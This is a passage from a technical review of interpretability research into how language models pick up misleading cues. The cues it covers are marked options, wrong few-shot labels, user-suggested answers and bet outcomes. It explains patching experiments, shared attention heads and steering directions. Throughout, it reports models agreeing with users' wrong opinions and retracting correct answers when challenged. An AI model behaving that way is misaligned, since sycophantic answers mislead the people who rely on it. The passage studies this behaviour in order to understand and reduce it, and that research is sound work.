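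This process changes when the question comes before the list. The model can then check each item as it reads it and store a flag at the matching item. Sen Sharma and colleagues transplanted such a flag by copying an item's activity from a prompt in which that item was the right answer. The model then selected the flagged item, even though neither question in the test asked for it. Flags had little influence when the question came after the list.

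In a squares prompt, the demonstrations come before the final options, so the model could store a flag at the marked option in the same way. But each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so if the square follows the option's text, as in the example at the start of this report, the position of the letter "B" can't contain information about the square. An attention head must either carry the letter forward to the square's position or use the square to determine which letter to look up.

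The filter heads may also work less well for the squares. They transferred well between categories of meaning, such as fruit and professions, but succeeded only 4% of the time on queries for rhyming words. A printed square is easier to detect than a rhyme, but it isn't part of an option's meaning either. Sen Sharma and colleagues also stated their rule in words, while the squares demonstrations leave the rule unstated.

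The closest evidence on the squares comes from the study of shared attention heads. Gupta and colleagues took two models before and after the last stage of their training and gave each version the other's attention patterns in six middle layers. They tested squares and one other cue, neither used to develop the method. The versions measurably differed in three of the four combinations of model and cue, and in those three the swap moved the cue's effect 48 to 78% of the way to the other version's level. However, swapping the patterns in one random set of layers moved it 47% of the way, and the experiment doesn't show whether the attention patterns were applying a rule.

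### Hindsight: won means yes, lost means no

For the bets, the model would first set up the rule "won means yes, lost means no", then read the result of the final bet and convert it to Y or N. This rule should be easier to store in one vector than the rule about squares. If a model represents "won" and "lost" as opposite ends of one direction, even a rank-one map can turn them into Y and N.

The model might store the expected-value rule at the same time. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) argues that models can learn several tasks from one prompt at once. The bets were designed to fit two rules, and if the model stores both, its answer would depend on which has more influence at the end.

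*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) suggests a possible reason why one exception can tip this balance. In simple mapping tasks, a function vector is close to a sum of contributions from each demonstration, and attention shifts towards the demonstrations that make clear which task is meant. A bet whose result and expected value disagree can make this clear, which none of the ten original bets can, so it might count for more than one-eleventh of the evidence. This would fit the improvement in the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model, but nobody has checked whether attention shifts this way on the bets.

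There is less direct evidence for the bets than for the squares, because the attention swap did not include the bets. In the alignment-tuning study, Gupta and colleagues recorded activity for both cues only at the last position of the prompt, so their recordings can't show how a rule forms during the demonstrations.

### How to test for a stored rule

A patching experiment on the squares would need two prompts with the same four demonstrations, each with four options. In the *rule prompt*, every square stands beside the correct option. In the *neutral prompt*, only one of the four does, so the squares predict nothing. The two prompts end in different questions:

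| | Rule prompt | Neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer to the final question | (D) | (A) |
| Marked option in the final question | (B) | (C) |
| Answers in the demonstrations | only (A) and (D) | only (A) and (D) |

The model should answer (B) to the rule prompt and (A) to the neutral one. If it answers (C) to the neutral prompt, the square attracts it even without the demonstrations' influence, and a rule isn't needed to explain that answer. If it answers (B) to the rule prompt, it can't have copied that letter from a demonstration's answer.

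The experimenter would then copy the residual stream at the last position from the rule prompt into the neutral prompt, one layer at a time. An answer of (C) would mean that copying had transferred the rule, because the model would be applying it to a new question, while (B) would mean that it had transferred only the finished answer. If the model stores a rule, its answer should therefore be (A) when an early layer is copied, (C) for a middle layer and (B) for a layer near the end. Otherwise, it should change directly from (A) to (B).

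A second patch would test for a flag. For this, both prompts need the same final question, with (A) correct and (C) marked, and the experimenter copies only the activity at its options. The accounts predict different results:

| Account | Patch at the last position, middle layers | Patch at the final question's options |
|---|---|---|
| Rule stored at the last position | (C) | (A) |
| Flag stored at the marked option | (A) | (C) |
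| Label copied from a demonstration | never (C) | never (C) |

Both patches could produce (C), since Sen Sharma and colleagues found that the two ways of selecting can operate together. If neither does, the rule might still be spread across the demonstrations, as the failures of single-position patching suggest. Copying the activity at all four demonstration answers at once would test that.

The bets allow a similar test despite having only two answers. The rule prompt would contain ten bets whose results and expected values agree, followed by a good bet that lost, so the cued answer is N. The neutral prompt would contain bets whose results and expected values agree only half the time, followed by a bad bet that won. A model that judges this last bet correctly also answers N. If patching the last position from the rule prompt into the neutral prompt changes the answer to Y, the result rule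 must have moved, because both original answers were N. The reverse pair, in which both original answers are Y and the rule predicts N, would rule out a general shift towards Y.

To separate a stored rule from label copying, the experimenter could insert the same vector into a prompt that contains only the final bet. Copying heads would have no earlier labels to copy, but a stored rule should still push the answer towards the result. The experimenter would need to compare this answer with the model's answer about the same bet without the vector, because the model may already favour winning bets. In all these tests, the experimenter would also need to check that the model is answering the final question and not the first demonstration.

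## Do different cues reach the answer through the same attention heads?

A model may need different steps to pick up a wrong label in an earlier example than to pick up an opinion from the user. Both cues could still act through the same few attention heads, because the model has to turn either one into an answer letter. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta and colleagues tested four kinds of cue and found that, in most of the models, the same few heads accounted for most answer flips under all four.

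The four cues were the suggested-answer cue, the wrong few-shot cue, a *prior commitment* (an earlier answer that the prompt falsely attributes to the model), and a *distractor fact* (an irrelevant fact about a wrong option). The researchers did not patch any heads on the squares cue and did not test bets at all.

### Ranking heads by patching

Gupta and colleagues collected flips and used activation patching to find the responsible heads, resetting a head's output at the *answer position*, the last token of the prompt, to its value without the cue. They did this in two rounds:

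1. They patched every head in a band of middle layers one at a time, and ranked the heads by the share of flips each one reversed. The band covered about 40% of the model's depth in most cases.
2. They patched the top eight heads together, on other flips, and compared the result with random sets of eight.

| Model | Top 8 heads: flips reversed | Top 16 heads: flips reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 94% |
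| Qwen-2.5-7B | 85% | 96% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69% | 88% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 44% | 58% |

Random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8% of flips. Eight heads are less than 1% of the 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B. In the smaller Gemma-2-2B, a set of seven heads reversed 80% of suggested-answer flips.

Qwen-2.5-14B is the exception, since even sixteen heads reversed little more than half of its flips. Ranking its heads on only two of the four cues may have lowered this result. The Llama figure may be slightly too high, because a fifth of the test flips were also used to rank the heads. Neither problem is nearly large enough to explain the gap between the chosen heads and the random ones.

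These pooled figures don't show that the cues share heads, since the eight heads could include two for each cue. Gupta and colleagues therefore ranked the heads again using only three cues and tested the top eight on the fourth.

| Cue left out of the ranking | Llama-3.1-8B: flips reversed | Gemma-2-9B: flips reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer | 90% | 75% |
| Prior commitment | 98% | 60% |
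| Distractor fact | 81% | 69% |
| Wrong few-shot | 93% | 69% |

Random sets of heads averaged 1% to 6%. Llama's top two heads were the same whichever cue the researchers left out, and so were Gemma's top three. Each percentage is based on only 32 to 40 flips, so Gemma's 69% for the wrong few-shot cue could plausibly be between about 50% and a little over 80%. Even 50% would be far above the average for random sets, and these heads were chosen without using any few-shot prompts.

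### One flip, from the cue to the letter

For each question, Gupta and colleagues find the token to which each head attends most from the answer position. They call a head a *reader* if this token is usually the letter of the cued option, and a *writer* if the token is usually something else but patching the head reverses many flips.

In Gemma-2-2B, the proposed sequence for a suggested answer looks like this, using the photosynthesis question from earlier:

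1. Without a cue, the model answers (C), carbon dioxide. The user then adds "I think the answer is B."
2. At the answer position, readers in layers 13 and 14 attend mostly to a letter "B" in the prompt and add their output to the residual stream.
3. Writers in layers 15 to 17 take in the changed residual stream and add outputs that favour "B".
4. After the last layer, "B" has a higher score than "C", and the model answers (B).

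With the wrong few-shot cue, the "B" could come from the label after the earlier copy of the question.

To test the link between steps 2 and 3, the researchers reset three early readers to their uncued outputs, which reversed 17 of 76 flips. When they also held the writers at their cued outputs, only 1 flip reversed, so the readers' effect passes through the writers. But resetting three random heads from the same layers reversed 10 flips, or 3 with the writers held fixed. The writers therefore seem to collect signals from many heads in these layers, not only from the readers.

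Researchers have tested this path only in Gemma-2-2B. The same order can't hold for all of Llama's heads, because its writer heads are in layers 15 and 17, while two of its three listed reader heads are in layers 18 and 20, too late to pass information to the writers.

The readers also have little effect by themselves. Patching any one of the listed readers in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, or either of two of the three in Llama, reversed almost no flips. In their later study of consistency training, Gupta and colleagues patched the two groups in Gemma-2-2B before any such training. Patching the readers reversed 26% of flips, patching the writers reversed 71%, and patching both reversed 82%.

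A reader head's attention is also weak evidence of what the head does. The letter "B" appears in the list of options and usually in the answer instruction, as well as in the cue, and a head may attend to it because the model is already about to answer "B". Gupta and colleagues checked this on prompts with no cue. The reader heads attended most strongly to the letter that the cue would later name in 22% to 47% of cases when the model happened to choose that letter, compared with 4% when it answered correctly.

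### Do the heads carry the cue or the answer?

The same doubt applies to the patching results. The model always answers with a letter, so a head that writes the chosen letter on any multiple-choice question would rank high for every cue. Resetting that head to its state in the uncued run would bring back the correct answer, because it was writing the correct letter in that run. The overlap between cues would then show only that they all change the answer, which the experiment's design already guaranteed.

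Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, ran a control for this in Llama-3.1-8B. They used three versions of each question: a plain one, one in which the user names a wrong option, and one with no user opinion in which two options swap labels. Suppose the correct answer, helium, is (D) and hydrogen is (B). The model answers (B) when the user names (B), and also when the labels are swapped, because helium is then (B).

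The researchers patched heads from the plain version into each of the others. A head that only writes the answer should matter in both cases, while a head that carries the user's opinion should matter only when the user states one. They found both kinds. From layer 17 onwards, a head's effects in the two cases were strongly correlated (0.85), but in earlier layers the correlation was only 0.26. A few heads in those earlier layers, which Chen and colleagues call *opinion heads*, mattered mainly when the user had stated an opinion.

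Patching the whole residual stream at the last position instead showed that the opinion began to affect the output at around layer 12, five layers before the model's answer stabilized. Simple classifiers could predict the user's option from the opinion heads' outputs, but not the correct option. Removing a small set of these heads eliminated most of the model's agreement with wrong opinions and left accuracy on prompts without an opinion almost unchanged. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the opinion was spread over more heads.

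The set of heads that Gupta and colleagues found in Llama probably mixes the two kinds. Its strongest member, head 24 in layer 17 (L17.H24), is where Chen and colleagues' answer-writing heads begin. Two other answer-writing heads are in layer 15, among the layers where the opinion arrives. The evidence that different cues share the last step is therefore good, but the evidence that they share the earlier heads is weaker. Nobody has run the label-swap control with the wrong few-shot cue, which would show how many of the heads behind that cue's 93% only write the answer.

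### Patching and removing a head give different results

In the consistency-training study, resetting L17.H24 alone reversed 46% of flips in untrained Llama. But Gupta and colleagues searched 40 to 50 heads per model, replacing each head's output with its average, and found that in four of five models, replacing the best head reduced cue-following by at most one percentage point more than replacing a random head. In OLMo-2-7B, replacing the best head reduced cue-following from 58% to 48%, but also lowered accuracy without a cue from 100% to 83%.

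These results are compatible, because a reset both removes the head's support for the cued answer and adds support for a competing one. As an invented example, suppose "B" leads "C" by 1.5 points and the head contributes 1 point to "B". Replacing the head's output with an average removes that point, and "B" still wins by 0.5. Replacing it with the output from the uncued run also adds a point to "C", which then wins by 0.5. A high reversal rate therefore shows that resetting a head can change the answer, but the cue may still work without that head.

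By contrast, Chen and colleagues report that removing even one opinion head substantially raised accuracy when the model was given a wrong opinion. They tested only one kind of cue, and only on questions where the opinion had changed the model's answer, which may explain part of the disagreement.

### The same head in persuasion experiments

Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) found L17.H24 using quite different prompts, months before *Many Biases, One Circuit* appeared. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, they placed a passage arguing for a wrong answer before the list of options, using a logical argument, an appeal to authority or an appeal to emotion. In Llama-3-8B, the predecessor of the Llama model above, resetting L17.H24 raised the probability of the correct answer by 47 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the next best head. In OLMo-2-7B, both studies found that L18.H19 was the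 strongest head. Two of Llama's weaker persuasion heads, L15.H8 and L15.H11, also appear in both studies.

Sun and colleagues also tested L17.H24 by restoring only its attention from the uncued run, leaving the content it reads unchanged. This raised the probability of the correct answer by 42 points, almost as much as resetting the head's whole output. The head attends to one of the options and copies that option's identity to the answer position, apparently without weighing the arguments. Its outputs form four separate clusters, one for each letter, and when persuasion succeeds, the output jumps from one cluster to another.

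A change in the options' representations makes the head attend to a different option. The tokens of each option have a component along one direction in the residual stream, and the option with the largest component gets the most attention. Increasing this component at the end of an option made the model choose that option more often in all four model families tested. Heads in earlier layers set the component after attending to key words in the passage, such as the name of the wrong country.

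This may explain why L17.H24 counts as a writer even though it reads an option. Gupta and colleagues call a head a reader only if it attends most strongly to the option's letter. A head that attends most strongly to the line break after option (B) would not qualify, even though it also copies "B". The distinction between readers and writers therefore depends partly on which token of the option a head uses.

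The persuasion route also requires the passage to come before the options, because otherwise it can't change the model's representations of their tokens. A cue that follows the options has to reach the answer position another way, perhaps through heads like Chen and colleagues' opinion heads. Demonstrations always come before the final options, so few-shot cues could use either route.

### Squares and bets

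Sun and colleagues' account suggests how a model might follow the squares. The letter "B" comes before the square, so the model can't encode the square at the letter's position, but it can at the line break that ends the option. In the persuasion experiments, the end of each option already carried the option's identity. One untested possibility is that the demonstrations lead earlier heads to raise the attention component wherever a square appears, and that L17.H24 then copies the marked letter just as it copies the persuaded one.

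There is little published data on squares. For this cue, *Many Biases, One Circuit* reports only behavioural results, the attention-pattern swap described in the previous section, and a measurement of the readers' attention. In Gemma-2-2B, that attention separated flipped from resisted cases almost perfectly for squares and for one other cue, with AUROCs of 0.985 and 0.998. But the readers also attend to whichever letter the model is about to choose, so we would expect a high AUROC even if they did not help cause the flip.

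The consistency-training study comes closer, because it patched heads on flips pooled over six cues, including squares. In the untrained models, patching the seven Gemma heads reversed 82% of these flips, and patching three Llama heads reversed 65%. Patching random sets of heads reversed at most 7%. The study has no separate figure for squares. Leaving out both few-shot cues lowered Llama's figure from 65% to 63%, so the few-shot flips as a group must have reversed at least as often as the rest.

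Some of these flips may be spurious, however, because the first-letter problem affects the patching in both studies. Resetting the answer-writing heads would also "reverse" a spurious flip, since their outputs without the cue favour the correct letter. This could also affect Llama's 93% for the wrong few-shot cue. Repeating the patching on prompts where the model demonstrably answers the last question would make the results more convincing.

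None of these studies includes patching results for the hindsight cue. Some of Chen and colleagues' other tests suggest that which heads are involved depends on how a cue points to its answer. The opinion heads also carried opinions that described the wrong option without using any of its words. But when the user only asked "Are you sure?", a different set of heads suppressed the model's first answer and promoted another.

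Gupta and colleagues found a partial overlap in the heads involved when a user challenged a correct answer. Resetting the heads they had identified reversed 75% of the resulting retractions in Gemma-2-2B and 44% in Llama, where the whole effect came from the writer heads. The result of a bet points to Y or N only because of the demonstrations, since it doesn't itself name or describe an answer. The early heads involved could therefore be different even if the last step is the same.

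### Free-form answers

If the shared heads mainly write option letters, they should matter less when there are no letters to write. Gupta and colleagues tested this with trivia questions that have no option letters and in which the user states a wrong belief. In Gemma-2-2B, resetting the shared heads reversed only 16% of flips, compared with 1% to 7% for random sets of heads. In Llama, it reversed 4 of 56 flips, one more than the best random set. Resetting only the writer heads in Llama reversed 10 of 56.

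The heads had a moderate effect when the options were still listed but the model had to answer with an option's text. Resetting them reversed 20% of flips in Gemma and 15% in Llama, compared with less than 4% for random heads.

Chen and colleagues found stronger evidence that their early heads work across formats: eight of the ten heads with the largest effect on multiple-choice questions were also in the top ten for free-form trivia. They measured how far a patch moved the scores, while Gupta and colleagues counted only complete reversals, so the two tests aren't directly comparable. Still, the difference makes sense if the heads that take up an opinion work in both formats and those that write the answer letter don't.

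One of Gemma's writers, L17.H3, attends to the cue even in free-form prompts. When Gupta and colleagues blocked attention to the six tokens the head attended to most, the model answered 88% of the questions correctly, about as many as when they blocked attention to the wrong answer. However, resetting the circuit's outputs rarely restores the correct answer.

### Heads that help a model resist

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) seems at first to contradict the other three studies. It compared the heads whose outputs differ most between true and false statements with those whose outputs differ most between right and wrong user opinions. Across twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, 40% to 87% of the top heads were the same. Setting the shared heads' outputs to zero in Gemma-2-2B raised agreement with wrong opinions from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on plain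 factual statements stayed at about 70%.

Resetting Gupta and colleagues' heads makes the same model follow cues less, so the two sets must do at least partly different jobs. Pandey's heads seem to detect that a statement is false, and the model is more easily swayed without that signal. This fits how the researchers chose the heads. Pandey ranked them by how much their outputs change when a claim is wrong, while Gupta and colleagues ranked them by whether resetting them restores the correct answer.

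Pandey's controls also show that shared heads are limited evidence of a shared mechanism. Even unrelated tasks, such as judging sentiment or topic, shared four to seven times as many top heads with agreement as chance would predict. Some heads are active in many tasks. When users gave opinions on contested questions with no factual answer, many of the same heads were active, but their outputs pointed in a direction almost perpendicular to the one for factual errors. Two cues can therefore use the same heads but write to the residual stream in different directions.

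## Does each cue have its own direction in the model's activations?

Researchers use patching to find the parts of a model that carry a cue. They can also compare the model's whole state at the last position of the prompt between cases where a cue changed the answer and cases where it didn't. In the alignment-tuning study, Gupta and colleagues did this for seven cues in five tuned models. For six of the cues, including squares and wrong few-shot labels, the difference gives a direction that helps predict whether the cue will change the model's answer to a new question. Several cues have nearly the same direction in some models but not in others.

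### From two averages to a direction

For each cue and question collection, the researchers recorded the residual stream at the last position of every cued prompt, after each layer. They averaged these activations over the flipped cases and over the resisted ones, and took the difference:

$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{flipped}} - \mu_{\text{resisted}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{flipped}} - \mu_{\text{resisted}} \rVert}$$

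The division gives $d$ a length of 1. They joined all layers into one long vector, so $d$ has 131,072 components in Llama-3.1-8B, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose a model flipped on two questions and resisted on two others:

| Case | Activation | Score along $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped | (3, 4) | 5.0 |
| Flipped | (5, 2) | 4.6 |
| Resisted | (0, 0) | 0.0 |
| Resisted | (2, −2) | −0.4 |
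| New case | (2, 3) | 3.6 |
| New case after subtracting 3$d$ | (0.2, 0.6) | 0.6 |

The flipped cases average (4, 3) and the resisted ones average (1, −1). Dividing the difference, (3, 4), by its length, 5, gives $d$ = (0.6, 0.8). A case's score is 0.6 times its first number plus 0.8 times its second. The new case scores 3.6, which is closer to the flipped cases' average score of 4.8 than to the resisted cases' average of −0.2, so we would predict a flip.

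An experimenter steers the model by subtracting a multiple of $d$ from its activations as it runs. In the last row, this moves the new case close to the resisted ones. If the real model's answer then returns to the correct option, the direction affects the answer as well as predicting it.

### Prediction on a collection left out

A direction calculated from one question collection might reflect a quirk of those questions. Gupta and colleagues therefore averaged the directions from three collections and used the average to score cases from the fourth. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

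| Cue | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Wrong few-shot | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Suggested answer | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Average of all cues tested | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.76 |

All 116 combinations of model, cue and left-out collection scored above the average for random directions. But the few-shot cues are harder to predict than suggested answers in every model, and some of their scores are only a little better than chance.

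The first-letter problem may be part of the reason. If some recorded "flips" are actually answers to the first demonstration, the labels are partly random, which adds noise to both the direction and the test of it. The few-shot scores fall furthest below the suggested-answer score in Llama and OLMo, by about 0.2, and both models showed signs of answering the demonstrations first. Mistral showed the same signs, but its gap is only about 0.1, similar to Qwen and Gemma, so the first-letter problem can't be the whole explanation.

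The direction could also have reflected a preference for particular letters. If the cue often pointed to B and the correct answer was often C, the difference between the averages would include a preference for B over C. Gupta and colleagues checked this by resampling the cases so that every letter was equally common as the cued answer among flips and as the correct answer among resisted cases. Each letter then contributes equally to both averages, so its effect cancels out.

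The average AUROC changed by at most 0.041 in any model, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The new directions were also similar to the old ones, with average cosines of 0.72 to 0.91. (A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 that they are perpendicular.) These results make a letter preference an unlikely explanation, but they don't rule out a more general signal, such as "the cued option is winning", whatever its letter. Only 11 to 18 combinations of cue and collection per model had enough cases for this test.

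### Steering recovers some of the lost answers

For the steering test, the researchers subtracted the direction at every layer, again only at the last position. For each model, they used the strength that restored the most flipped answers while preserving at least 90% of the answers that had stayed correct despite the cue. This restored 7% of flipped answers in Llama, 13% in Mistral, 15% in Gemma, 16% in OLMo and 20% in Qwen. Subtracting random directions at the same strength restored under 5%. On prompts without a cue, accuracy stayed at 94 to 98%.

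Steering restored about 7 to 13% of the flips caused by the wrong few-shot cue, compared with 15 to 20% for suggested answers. These gains are modest compared with patching eight heads, which reversed most flips in three of the models. One likely reason is that a patch restores the activity from the uncued run of the same question, which includes the model's correct answer. Steering adds the same vector to every question, so it can weaken the cue's effect but can't supply the answer.

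A direction can also predict a behaviour very well and barely control it. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied models that give up a correct answer when the user asks "are you sure?". In Gemma-3-4B, a classifier on the residual stream recognised these retractions with 99.6% accuracy. The researchers then steered along directions from such classifiers and measured how often the models still retracted correct answers:

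| Where they steered | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Selected attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Attention heads, random direction | 45.1% | 42.7% |

Steering the residual stream had no useful effect in Gemma, and in Llama it had no more effect than steering along a random direction. Steering the attention heads worked better in both models. The labelled examples include the model's second answer, which often opens with an apology, so the near-perfect classifier may partly detect the wording of a retraction already made. Gupta and colleagues avoid this problem by recording activations before the model writes anything.

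### Qwen's cues overlap and Llama's mostly don't

If two cues worked through one common signal, their directions should be similar. In the alignment-tuning study, this was true of Qwen but largely untrue of Llama:

| Pair of cues | Cosine in Qwen | Cosine in Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Squares and wrong few-shot | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| Squares and suggested answer | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| Wrong few-shot and suggested answer | 0.84 | 0.10 |
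| Distractor fact and suggested answer | 0.85 | 0.56 |

The other models fall between Qwen and Llama or resemble Llama. These four cues overlap more with each other than with the remaining ones in Gemma and, slightly, in Mistral, but not in OLMo. Consistent with this, when Gupta and colleagues used one of the four cues' directions to predict flips under another, the average AUROC was 0.79 in Qwen and 0.55 in Llama.

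Llama's directions for squares and wrong few-shot labels may look unrelated only because the study measured them imprecisely. In a space with thousands of dimensions, noisy estimates of the same direction are nearly perpendicular, and Llama's estimates are noisy. Its directions for squares from different collections have an average cosine of only 0.22 with one another, and its directions for wrong labels average 0.23, compared with 0.70 and 0.74 for Qwen.

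A standard correction shows how much this matters. If directions from different collections have an average cosine of $r$ and differ only by independent noise, the average of four of them has a reliability of

$$\frac{4r}{1+3r},$$

which is 0.53 for squares in Llama and 0.54 for wrong few-shot. If the two cues had exactly the same true direction, we would expect a measured cosine of about √(0.53 × 0.54), or 0.53. The actual value is zero, so noise alone doesn't explain the lack of overlap. In Qwen the expected value would be 0.91, so the measured 0.78 means the cues are close but probably not identical.

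Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) independently found a similar contrast between models in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*. They compared the directions for giving in to a user on factual questions and on matters of opinion. The cosine between the two directions was 0.84 in Gemma-3-12B and −0.11 in the same Llama model that Gupta and colleagues used. Neither behaviour involves demonstrations, but the result makes it more plausible that the overlap between directions depends on the model.

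In both models, steering with another cue's direction restored about three quarters as many flips as steering with the cue's own, even though most of Llama's directions hardly overlap. When the steering strength was chosen only to restore as many flips as possible, a cue's own direction restored 29% of flips in Llama, another cue's direction restored 22%, and a random direction restored under 1%. In Qwen, the figures were 18.5%, 13% and 4%.

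One possible explanation is that the cosine is computed over all layers at once, so layers with large activations dominate it. Two directions could differ in those layers and still be similar in the layers where steering changes the answer. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) offers a different explanation for similar cases: a difference of averages tends to overlap with every linear signal that separates the two groups, so steering along it can shift several related behaviours at once. Nobody has tested either explanation on these cues.

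### The hindsight direction is close to unmeasured

The prediction table has no row for the hindsight cue because that cue has only one collection of bets, so none could be held out for testing. A weaker test, splitting the bets into two halves, would have been possible in Llama, which had 33 flipped and 27 resisted cases. The other models had too few flipped cases, too few resisted cases, or both.

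Gupta and colleagues included hindsight when they tested directions across cues in Llama and Qwen, but they drew no conclusion about it. Their count of pairs that transfer better than chance covers only the other six cues. They calculated each score's uncertainty from how much it varied between collections, which they could not do for hindsight because the bets were its only test set.

When a direction is tested on the bets, even a score well above or below 0.5 would be weak evidence because there are so few cases. With Qwen's 8 flipped and 14 resisted cases, a direction unrelated to flipping would score between about 0.24 and 0.76 in 95% of samples. For Llama, the range would be about 0.35 to 0.65. When a direction is computed from the bets and tested on the larger question collections, the test set is big enough, but Qwen's direction is based on an average over only eight flips. These experiments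 therefore don't show whether judging a bet by its result has its own direction or shares one with squares.

### Question difficulty or the answer itself

It is still unclear what the direction represents for the cues that researchers can test, but it may be the difficulty of the question. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, the model's confidence before the cue predicted flips with an average AUROC of 0.69. In the other study, the directions for squares and wrong few-shot had average AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.70 across the five models. The few-shot directions may therefore predict flips no better than the model's earlier confidence, though the comparison is loose because the two studies used different prompts and models.

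Gupta and colleagues tested this more directly in *Many Biases, One Circuit*. They calculated a flip direction and a confidence direction in six base models and their tuned versions, then tested both on new questions. The flip direction scored 0.60 to 0.87 and predicted flips better than the confidence direction in 11 of the 12 models. The average cosine between the two directions was −0.17, whereas it should be close to −1 if flips reflected only low confidence.

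That is good evidence that flip directions contain more than difficulty, but it doesn't show how much more. The confidence direction predicted flips far worse than confidence itself, so it misses much of what makes a question easy to flip. A stricter test would match each flipped case with a resisted case in which the model had been equally confident.

The signal could instead reflect the model's answer. At the last position the model is about to write a letter, so a difference between flipped and resisted cases may show that the cue changed the answer without showing how. The depth of the signal is consistent with this explanation. When Gupta and colleagues tested each layer separately, prediction peaked 55% to 74% of the way through the tuned models. In Llama the peak was at layer 17 of 32, where Chen and colleagues found that the model begins to retrieve its answer.

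Successful steering doesn't show that a cue has its own direction, because steering against the answer a model is forming also changes the output. It would help to compare two groups of cases in which the model follows the cue. Vennemeyer and colleagues did this for user opinions. They compared cases where a model repeats a user's false claim with cases where it repeats a true one, using only questions the model could answer by itself.

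In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for true agreement (agreeing with a true claim) and false agreement (agreeing with a false one) were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99. By layer 25, the cosine had fallen to 0.07. Averaged across layers, steering towards false agreement changed its rate by 17 percentage points, while the larger of the changes in true agreement and praise was 1 point. The late layers therefore represent the two kinds of agreement differently, even though both appear as agreement in the output. But the researchers recorded activations at the end of the sentence, after the claim was complete, so part of the difference may be that one statement is true and the other false.

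The same design would work for the squares. An experimenter could compare flips with prompts where the square still marks the *correct* option in the final question. The model would choose the marked option in both cases, so a signal that only reflects its preference for that option would cancel out.

### Why separate directions are compatible with shared heads

The results from Llama seem to conflict. Heads selected without any few-shot prompts reversed most of the flips to wrong answers caused by the few-shot cue, but the directions for the few-shot cue and for suggested answers have a cosine of only 0.10.

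However, what an attention head writes depends on what it attends to. Chen and colleagues could predict the correct answer from Llama's answer-writing heads when the user gave no opinion, and the wrong answer from the same heads when an opinion had changed the model's choice. Sun and colleagues found that the part of such a head's output that affects the choice lies in a three-dimensional space, the smallest that can hold four equally spaced points, one per letter. With that spacing, the step from C to B is perpendicular to the step from A to D, so one head can write in perpendicular directions while doing the same job.

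Letters can't be the main reason the cues differ, though, because balancing the letters removed their contribution and left the flip directions largely intact. The directions more likely differ because of what happens before the shared heads. A wrong label in a demonstration and an opinion from the user reach the last position by different routes and may produce different activations there, which the shared heads then turn into a letter.

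The patching experiments show that the heads carry several cues, and the held-out tests show that the directions differ. No study has measured both the heads and the directions on the same few-shot flips, so the link between the two parts of this account is inferred.

Similar combinations occur elsewhere. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) used persona instructions to make Gemma-2-9B agree with users warmly, with flattery, or to avoid conflict. A linear classifier separated the three styles perfectly from layer 14 onwards, but the styles relied on largely the same attention heads. Of 96 heads, 26 mattered more for warm agreement than for the other styles, and none mattered specifically for either of the others. Some separation is unsurprising because the instructions differed, but the classifier still reached 96.7% when only the described situation varied.

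Genadi and colleagues found a partial version of the same result. About a third of the attention heads most informative about retractions were also among the most informative about truthfulness, but the retraction and truthfulness directions within the heads had an average cosine similarity of −0.22.

Gupta and colleagues calculated a direction for each layer, so the data to test where the few-shot cues' directions separate may already exist. Three of Llama's shared heads are in layers 15 and 17. If the directions for wrong labels and suggested answers are far apart before layer 15, the difference comes from earlier layers. If they separate only after layer 17, the shared heads probably produce different outputs for each cue. The result would apply only to immediate single-letter replies, because in a pilot test with written reasoning the directions were much weaker and pointed a different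 way.

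## Does cue-following come from pretraining or from later tuning?

Pretrained models probably already follow cues, and later tuning changes how strongly they do so and in which kinds of prompt. In July 2026, researchers reached nearly the opposite conclusion, largely because they tested base models in a format most of those models can barely use. Most of the evidence concerns suggested answers, with less on squares and wrong labels and very little on bets.

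After pretraining a model, developers turn it into an assistant in stages. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains it on example responses, and *direct preference optimisation* (DPO) then trains it to prefer the better of two responses. Some developers add reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can verify as correct. Prompts for tuned models use a *chat format*, in which special markers separate the user's turns from the assistant's.

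### Base models that almost never flip

In the alignment-tuning study from July, Gupta and colleagues gave five base models exactly the same prompts as their tuned versions. Across seven cues, four base models flipped only 0.2% to 4% as often as the tuned ones. Llama's base model flipped 11 times and its tuned version 5,953 times. Their counts give these flip rates for the two main few-shot cues:

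| Model | Squares: base | Squares: tuned | Wrong few-shot: base | Wrong few-shot: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 60% | 0.3% | 53% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.2% | 65% | 0.2% | 25% |
| Mistral-7B | 5% | 55% | 3% | 64% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 8% | 49% | 7% | 60% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 41% | 27% | 45% | 12% |

The researchers also looked for traces of the cues inside the base models. Most base models flipped too rarely for the researchers to compute a direction from those flips, so they used the tuned models' flips instead. They tested whether a base model's activations could separate the questions on which its tuned version had flipped from those on which it had resisted. The questions that caused flips may just be harder, so they repeated the test without the cue.

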